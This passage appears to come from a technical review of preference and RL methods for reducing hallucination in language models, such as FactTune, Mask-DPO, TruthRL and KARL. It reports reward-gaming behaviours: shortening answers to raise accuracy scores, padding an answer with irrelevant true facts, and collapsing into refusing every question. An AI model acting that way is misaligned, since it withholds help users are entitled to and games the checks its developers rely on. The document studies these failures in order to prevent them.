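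Length is part of the explanation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that human annotators and reward models prefer longer answers even when quality is equal, and longer answers tend to be less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct claims in biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Confidence also influences annotators, who might prefer a polished sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra".

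### The DPO loss

Most factual preference training uses DPO, which has this loss for each pair of answers:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $P_\theta$ is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy made before this stage. The first ratio measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a smaller change.

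Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if they fell by 5 and 15 respectively, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes DPO as lowering the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones, which can harm the model's performance on similar answers. If a rejected biography contains true facts, training may also make the model less likely to state them.

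### FactTune

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) kept the DPO loss and used automatic fact-checking to choose the preferred answers. To train with this method, called FactTune, they sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 then split each biography and answer into atomic claims.

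One version of FactTune uses FActScore to check each claim against Wikipedia. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. This measures how consistently the model answers, not whether its answers match the claim. If a biography says that Ma plays the flute and the model answers "cello" 18 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.9. The method can still work if a model's false claims mostly concern topics on which its answers vary.

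Each answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. FactTune compares every pair of answers to the same question and prefers the one with the higher score, so ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs. It first trains the model on all the sampled answers with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. Llama-2-chat is the chatbot version of the model, which Meta trained on human preferences.

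| | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

Tian and colleagues report that, compared with Llama-2-chat, FactTune reduced the share of incorrect claims by 58% in biographies (from 25.2% to 10.5%) and by 40% in answers to medical questions (from 36.4% to 21.7%). The improvement didn't come merely from making fewer claims. On average, the biographies lost two correct claims and more than four incorrect ones, while the medical answers gained about three correct claims.

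Llama-2-chat is a demanding baseline in some ways, but the comparison is partly unfair because it is a general assistant, while the FactTune models were trained on exactly these two tasks. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia version of FactTune to Llama-2-chat, the error rate fell by only about 33% for biographies and 13% for medical questions.

Paid human raters confirmed the gains. For Llama 1 7B, they judged 84.6% of the claims in FactTune's biographies correct, compared with 58.2% after SFT alone. After FactTune training, the biographies also had simpler sentences and sometimes presented facts out of chronological order.

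### Separate preferences for facts and helpfulness

FactTune's preferences reward only accuracy, but an assistant also has to do what users ask. Before designing FLAME's preference step, Lin and colleagues tested where the preferred answers should come from. They first had Llama 2 7B write the preferred biographies with retrieved documents and the rejected ones from memory. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but training on them raised false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When the model wrote both biographies from memory and the researchers used FActScore to pick the preferred one, false claims fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7. The pilot experiment for SFT had also favored training on answers written from memory.

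FLAME therefore takes both answers from the model itself. It builds one set of pairs from the model's ratings of helpfulness. For instructions that call for facts, it also uses a checker with access to retrieved documents to measure the share of true claims in each answer, then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It drops a factual pair if the two answers' helpfulness ratings differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale, to avoid teaching the model to prefer an unhelpful answer.

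The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B. Claims are counted per biography, and the win rate is against the model trained only on helpfulness pairs.

| Training | Win rate | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| With helpfulness pairs | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| With factual pairs | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 |
| With both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 |
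| FLAME's own SFT, then both | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Adding the factual pairs removed more than half of the false claims that the helpfulness pairs had introduced, without reducing helpfulness. But even the full method produced more false claims per biography than ordinary SFT, and many more than FLAME's supervised step alone (19.5). On the other two question sets, however, FLAME's preference step added true claims without adding false ones.

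In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) show that training on pairs chosen without regard to helpfulness can make a model's answers more accurate but less helpful. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answers, then applied DPO to pairs that differed in accuracy but were within about 10% of each other in length. Without that limit, the model could have learned to raise its accuracy by writing less. Across six sets of questions, the two steps raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 67.8% and the average number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 25.7. However, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. RL with a reward for both accuracy and helpfulness reached almost the same accuracy, and GPT-4o preferred those answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time.

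### Mask-DPO

FactTune and FLAME label whole answers, although most mix true and false statements. Suppose a model writes two short descriptions of Maren Oldvik, the invented violinist. The preferred one is "Maren Oldvik is a Norwegian violinist. She was born in 1987." The rejected one is "Maren Oldvik has recorded Grieg's violin sonatas. She was born in 1991." Only the 1991 birth year is false.

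| Sentence | True? | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: Norwegian violinist | Yes | Encourages | Encourages |
| Preferred: born in 1987 | Yes | Encourages | Encourages |
| Rejected: recorded Grieg | Yes | Discourages | Ignores |
| Rejected: born in 1991 | No | Discourages | Discourages |

Ordinary DPO discourages the true sentence about Grieg because it appears in the rejected answer. It can also encourage false statements. If the preferred answer had the right nationality but the wrong year, and the rejected answer had both wrong, ordinary DPO would encourage the wrong year.

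Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, fix both errors by leaving those sentences out of the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{true in } y^+} \log\frac{P_\theta(s_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} - \beta \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{false in } y^-} \log\frac{P_\theta(s_j)}{P_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}\right)$$

The probability of each sentence is conditioned on the question and all earlier sentences, so the model still reads the masked sentences as context. A fact-checking model called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence. For each question, the answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

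Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions on other topics. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 rated true rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. The number rated true rose from 461 to about 548, and the number rated false fell from 476 to 161. Ordinary DPO with the same labels reached 68.4%, so the mask accounts for about a third of the improvement.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, because Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results. Measured by FActScore, the improvement on the same questions was much smaller, from 19.4% to 25.6%, and the number of correct claims per answer barely changed. The choice of judge also affects training. Their version of FactTune, which used FActScore to choose the pairs, scored only 56.8% when graded with ANAH-v2, almost 12 points below ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's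 labels. This difference is larger than the one the mask made.

On biographies, which were not in the training data, the FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model therefore halved its errors partly by making 43% fewer claims. FactTune scored 38.0%, with more correct claims (15.9) but also more incorrect ones (24.0).

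Adding more topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. With 2,682 training questions, the model scored 65.0% when there were three questions on each of 894 topics, and 69.0% when every question had its own topic. With twice as many questions, the advantage of more topics shrank to 1.5 points.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores related topics close together, so correcting it on one topic also helps on nearby ones. To test this, they used the model's own internal representations to select training topics near to or far from the test topics. Training on near topics scored 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for far ones. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the difference was less than a point. This is good evidence that the benefit spreads between topics, but it doesn't show that the model has learned new facts. It may have learned which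 kinds of statement to avoid on related topics.

The source of the answers mattered here too. Training the model on preferred answers it had written with a reference document and rejected ones it had written without it lowered its score to 39.4%, about ten points below its starting score. This matches Lin and colleagues' result with retrieved documents.

### Learning from unreliable judges

All these methods inherit their judges' mistakes. Ye and colleagues try to reduce these mistakes by using two automatic metrics that take little compute and keeping only the pairs on which both agree. One metric compares the meaning of a summary with that of the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. The two summaries in a pair are usually very similar, such as the two most probable outputs of a beam search, so that differences in style don't influence the metrics. The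 metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs.

On news articles, training on the remaining pairs raised BART's AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models gained much less, with 2.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Using only one metric sometimes made these models worse than before training. The agreement filter usually helped, but it lowered the score of GPT-J, another older model, from 95.6 to 93.7 on Reddit posts. It also can't remove errors that both metrics make. ChatGPT preferred the original summaries in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the new ones left out details.

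In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct existing preference data instead. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated, and their method, F-DPO, swaps the preferred and rejected answers if only the rejected one is factual. For pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, F-DPO also subtracts a large constant from the gap between the log-ratios in the DPO loss. The loss then stays high until the model favours the factual answer by a wide margin.

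Ordinary DPO on the uncorrected pairs raised the share of hallucinated answers in five of seven models. For Qwen2 7B, the share was 18.2% before training, 23.8% after ordinary DPO and 8.2% after F-DPO. The harm from ordinary DPO may be greater here than in normal use, because Chaduvula and colleagues added synthetic false answers and rebalanced the mix of pairs. F-DPO didn't help every model. It raised Gemma 2 2B's share from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular errors.

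In tests on Qwen3 8B, the margin accounted for most of the reduction in hallucinated answers. Swapping the answers alone reduced them from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone reduced them to 15.0%. Using both reduced them to 8.4%.

### Preference pairs or token-level losses

The two approaches make different demands on a developer.

| | Preference pairs | Token-level losses |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Several sampled answers per question, each scored; new answers for each model | None for SEAL or the IDK token; reusable annotations for PRISM |
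| Granularity | Whole answers, or sentences in Mask-DPO | Single tokens, though PRISM scores risk by the sentence |
| Judge | Needed to rank answers, unless the model's own consistency replaces it | Optional |
| Answer length | Rises or falls with the choice of pairs | Depends mainly on the training answers |

Checking long answers is the main bottleneck in preference training. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions. The original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking all 40,000 one after another would take 55 days. Their faster version takes less than five seconds per answer, or about 56 hours for all of them, but it relies on a cluster of 32 GPUs. Developers also can't simply reuse the answers for another model. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama on pairs written by a different model, it scored 59.4% instead of 77.5%.

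Preference training directly discourages the model's own false claims, so it may be worth the extra resources for long answers, where a model makes many false claims that never appear in the training text.

No trial seems to have trained the same model on the same questions with both approaches. Xu and colleagues compared PRISM only with other forms of supervised fine-tuning, and Gu and colleagues compared Mask-DPO with other DPO methods and existing models. Yang and colleagues included DPO in their test of CASAL, but CASAL trains activations rather than token probabilities, and the questions had short answers.

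*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, although its token-level method is a form of RL and its questions come with documents. On RAGTruth, a set of such questions, 40.4% of Qwen3 8B's answers were free of hallucinations before training, compared with 56.2% after SFT, 52.4% after DPO and 98.4% after token-level RL. But RL with one reward per answer reached 92.0%, so most of the advantage over DPO can't come from scoring individual tokens. DPO also had by far the lowest score for informativeness, 11.6% compared with 71.1% for token-level RL.

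Finer labels are useful when only a small part of an answer is wrong. On financial questions, Li and colleagues found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.8% of each answer on average, so a penalty on the whole answer falls mostly on correct text. Penalising every token in a false claim, instead of just the wrong number or name, lowered a combined score for accuracy and informativeness from 53.6 to 38.6.

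But token-level labels also have to be accurate. When Li and colleagues deliberately left 20% of the hallucinated tokens unpenalised, the combined score fell to 48.7. When they marked 20% of the correct tokens as hallucinated, it fell to 33.2, partly because correct tokens are much more common, so the second change introduced many more errors. False alarms are a practical concern because human annotators confirmed only 81% of the hallucinations that the method's judge reported.

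## Trials of reinforcement learning that penalises false answers

Preference training usually works from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas RL scores new answers as the model changes. In mathematics and programming, RL usually rewards only a correct final answer.

### What rewarding only correctness does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but that reply earned no reward, the same as a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the models on word problems that were impossible to solve from the information given. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models declined 1% or fewer.

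As a remedy, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining those. OpenAI's o3-mini created these versions through edits such as deleting a condition, and a manual check found that about 87% of its edits were sound. The 7B Instruct model then declined 85% of the unsolvable word problems. Its average accuracy on five sets of solvable problems was 49.8%, compared with 53.4% when trained without the unanswerable examples. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 4% of the unsolvable word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable examples to learn to decline them.

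Shi and colleagues also tested the 7B model on SelfAware, a set of factual questions, but used only the unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located. The model's refusals rose from 9% to 99%. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show that the 7B model could recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

A model can also easily learn to reply "I don't know" without understanding why a question has no answer. Liang and colleagues therefore give 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing, such as the value of $y$ in a problem that never defines it. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. Even a wrong answer earns more than a refusal on these questions, so the reward teaches a model to spot incomplete questions but not to decline complete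 ones that it can't answer.

On ordinary factual questions, rewarding only correctness removes abstentions but doesn't always add errors. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way on Natural Questions. Llama 3.1 8B went from declining 6% of the questions to declining none, but its right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, so its errors fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen2.5 7B went from declining 32.5% to declining none. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its errors also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%. This training therefore adds the most errors in a model that was already declining many questions.

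### TruthRL's three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give abstention a reward of its own. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is:

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The expected reward for answering is higher than the zero reward for abstaining only when $p$ is greater than 50%. AA-Omniscience's net score has the same threshold, but here the threshold applies to training as well as grading.

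TruthRL trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of $G$ replies to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of reply $i$ is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group has two replies to a question about an obscure violinist's birth year, one abstention and one wrong year. Under a binary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both replies earn −1. Neither differs from the mean, so both have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, the abstention earns 0 and the wrong year earns −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

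In a larger group of $G$ responses, with $c$ right and $i$ wrong answers, the mean reward is $(c-i)/G$, so an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If a group of eight has one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the mean is −0.375, and training encourages abstention even though the model found the answer once. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the mean is +0.5, and training discourages abstention. Training therefore applies the 50% threshold to the model's own record on each question, so nobody has to label in advance which questions it knows.

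### Fewer false answers from memory

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two models on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the closed-book averages, as percentages of all questions. RLKF is a form of preference training that takes account of what the model knows.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
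|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| RL from human preferences | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 62.5 | 15.7 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| RL with binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

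For Llama, TruthRL cut the error rate from 53.1% to 20.5% while lowering accuracy by only 1.1 points. Abstentions rose by about as much as errors fell, so the model had learned to decline questions it used to get wrong rather than answer more of them correctly. It was much better at choosing which questions to decline than the model trained with R-Tuning, which lost 12 points of accuracy and reduced errors by less. Ordinary SFT raised Llama's error rate and lowered its accuracy, and RL from human preferences lowered its accuracy without reducing its errors.

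Qwen's result is less impressive because its accuracy fell by 4.1 points from 22.7%, a loss of nearly a fifth of its right answers.

The R-Tuning model also declined questions that didn't depend on obscure facts. Wei and colleagues found that it declined 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training.

### Setting the reward for an abstention

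If an abstention is given a reward of $r$ instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when $2p - 1 > r$, so the break-even confidence is $(1+r)/2$. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested three values of $r$ on CRAG, with documents supplied. At $r = -0.5$, where the break-even is 25%, Llama got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong. At 0 it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and at +0.5, where the break-even is 75%, it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong.

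They conclude that 0 is the best value, but their measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores abstentions as 0, so it favours a model trained by the same rule. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained at +0.5 would come first, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Small models can be very sensitive to this number. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied it for two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite 3.3 2B got 46.8% right and Qwen3 4B got 67.5%.

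| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 | 6 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, but the increase in Granite's refusals is far too large to be noise. At a reward of 0.3, the model declined every question, including those it had been getting right.

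The opposite problem occurs when a model almost never abstains before RL. On open-ended maths problems, Granite initially output "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. Training with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain before RL, using SFT on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After RL with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model declined to answer 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Compared with RL alone, it got 8 percentage points fewer problems wrong but 31 points fewer right, which makes it worse for most purposes.

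### The abstention trap

RL with an abstention reward fails mainly by teaching the model to refuse every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward. In runs with a batch size of 64, the model soon refused 100% of questions.

The model can fall into what has been called the abstention trap, in which it learns to abstain instead of recalling answers. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only errors and abstentions, and in such a group an abstention always has a positive advantage. These groups greatly outnumber those containing both a right answer and an abstention, so the model abstains more often before it has had much practice at recalling answers. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

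KARL bases each reply's reward on the whole group of replies. If at least one reply is right, right answers receive +1 and both errors and abstentions receive −1. If none is right, abstentions receive +1 and errors receive −1.

KARL also delays most of the pressure to abstain. In the first stage, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups made up only of errors and abstentions have no effect. The second stage applies the group-dependent reward to every question. The results on Natural Questions were:

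| | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

Of the two, only KARL raised accuracy above its starting level, but it left more errors than TruthRL's reward did. With Llama, KARL gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than TruthRL's reward, which is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one. With Qwen, it gave 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so its net score was lower, at 2 against 7. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because their reliability score penalises frequent refusals more heavily. On three other question sets, KARL had the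 higher net score with both models.

The delay seems to matter more than the new reward. When Llama trained with the group-dependent reward from the start, it got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to the result with TruthRL's reward. But too much delay is harmful. When the whole first stage rewarded only correctness, Llama stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

The group-dependent reward also counts a question as known if even one reply in the group is right, which can happen by luck. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a group of 16 replies has a 56% chance of containing at least one right answer. When it does, the reward treats an abstention as no better than an error, although the model would usually be wrong.

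### Why the refusals persist

Developers normally add a penalty, known as a KL anchor, for moving too far from the starting model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) showed why this penalty can fail to stop a model from sliding into constant refusal.

They treat the model as first deciding whether to answer. It answers with probability $P$, which depends on an internal score $v$ through $P = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and an abstention earns 0, then answering with a probability $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $q - \lambda(1-q)$. The push on $v$ is:

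$$P(1-P)\left[\,q - \lambda(1-q) - \beta(v - v_0)\,\right]$$

The first part in brackets comes from the reward and the last from the anchor, where $v_0$ is the starting score and $\beta$ sets the anchor's strength. The factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the reward's push to answer questions it knows and the anchor's pull back towards its old behaviour both weaken.

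Questions share the model's weights, so when the training set is hard enough that answering everything loses points on average, the difficult questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero as this happens, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well. If each question had its own separate score, training would reach roughly the right decision for each one.

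Che, Yuan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a deliberately unfavourable mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 held-out easy questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the facts.

In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then resumed answering many of the easy ones, though the researchers ran this test only once.

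Jha, Mahajan and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Granite's refusals jumped once the break-even confidence reached 50%, above the 46.8% of questions it answered correctly before training. Qwen3's initial accuracy of 67.5% was above the break-even confidence at every setting, and it never collapsed into refusing.

The theory also has to explain why TruthRL reduced errors without collapsing. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data may not have been hard enough to cause a collapse. The published scores are consistent with this. On CRAG, Llama's net score started at −4 closed-book and above zero with documents supplied. In KARL's comparison, the same reward led to far more refusals on Natural Questions, where Llama started at −17.

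GRPO largely cancels the effect of a larger penalty for errors once the model rarely answers. A group of 16 replies then usually contains at most one answer, whose advantage is $\sqrt{15}$ (about 3.9) if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong. This is true whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. A developer who sets the penalty at 9 to require 90% confidence would then be training the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. This doesn't affect TruthRL, whose penalty is already 1.

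### Training confidence instead of refusals

Che, Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also produces a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is:

$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and can change that threshold without retraining the model.

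The squared term is highest on average when $c$ equals the true probability of being right. Used alone, however, it can reward a model for becoming less accurate. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. If it instead answered wrongly every time and gave a confidence of 0, it would earn 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the first approach earns 1.39 on average and the second still earns 1.

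In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of easy questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A small classifier estimated confidence from the model's activations. It is not yet clear whether the method works when a model has to state its confidence in words.

### Rewards for long answers

The obvious reward for long answers is the share of claims that a checker can support, but a model can raise that share by writing less. Chen and colleagues found that training for accuracy alone makes answers shorter and less detailed.

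Adding a reward for the number of true claims creates another loophole, because a model can earn it with facts that barely relate to the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

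Their final reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. The third uses a judge model to compare the answer with one from the model before training, which discourages irrelevant facts.

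Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all true, and another makes 25, of which 20 are true. The short answer scores higher on the first part alone, 0.83 to 0.77. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 (an invented value), the detail term adds 0.18 to the short answer and 0.30 to the long one, so the long answer scores higher in total, 1.07 to 1.01.

Across six sets of questions, RL with this reward raised the share of supported claims by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims per answer by 23%. The same team's DPO training had nearly matched this accuracy but made answers less helpful, so RL's main advantage over DPO was keeping answers helpful. The accuracy gain may be somewhat inflated, because the reward came from a faster version of VeriScore, the checker that also graded the final answers.

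VeriScore compares claims with web search results, which is slow to do throughout training. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do the searching before training. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, check the claims against Wikipedia and turn the supported ones into a checklist. They also train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can judge statements that aren't on the checklist.

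During RL, each answer gets a recall score and a precision score. Recall is the share of the checklist's facts that the answer states correctly, and precision is the share of the facts it addresses that it states correctly. If a checklist has ten facts and an answer states six correctly, contradicts one and leaves out three, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 6/7, or 0.86. An answer that states one fact correctly and addresses no others has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1. A vague answer that addresses none of the facts gets zero for both.

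The checklist contains only facts that the base model produced at least once, so the recall score doesn't reward the model for stating facts it hasn't shown it knows. Li and colleagues report that their method achieved the best balance of precision and recall among the methods they tested, while rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall.

Both rewards discourage evasive answers better than they encourage appropriate refusals. In Chen and colleagues' formula, an empty answer and one with a single false claim both get zero from the first two parts. Li, Wang and colleagues' main truthfulness score is also zero for an answer without claims, and no claim can score below zero. A model with no information about a person therefore loses little reward by guessing instead of refusing, unless the part of the reward that measures general quality happens to favour a refusal.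 Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model avoided this problem by subtracting points for each false claim.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

Models that reason before answering can reach a correct answer through a false step. Standard GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a reply, so rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces the false step.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer from a supplied document. On a set of news questions, the document supported 67% of the answers from one 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but only 6% of the model's reasoning chains were free of unsupported sentences. That share rose to 39% when the researchers counted only the steps that mattered to the answer.

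Such steps matter even when the final answer is right. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported steps in these replies, and the model failed on 59% of them. They kept only the hardest of five questions in each case, which raised the figure.

The FaithRL method checks every sentence of the reasoning against the document. When the final answer is right, supported sentences earn +1 and unsupported ones −1. Training also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there, which gives a better and a worse continuation of the same beginning. The average share of supported answers across five question sets was 66% before training, 77% after standard GRPO and 80% after FaithRL. The two methods differed more in accuracy, measured by overlap with the reference answers. Accuracy fell from 45 to 39 with standard GRPO and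 rose to 62 with FaithRL.

When there is no document to check a model's answer against, the model's other answers can be used instead. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where a model's reasoning went wrong, then asked the model about the fact in that step as a separate question. The model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination. Training it to abstain would be the wrong remedy for these errors, because the model has the fact but fails to use it.

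One method rewards each step according to whether the model's other attempts at the same problem agree with it, giving more weight to attempts that reached the right answer. For Qwen3 4B, the gains over standard GRPO were mostly in maths. The model solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2025 competition instead of 8, but its score on HaluEval, a hallucination test, rose only from 51.1 to 52.4. The check would also miss a mistake that appears in every attempt.

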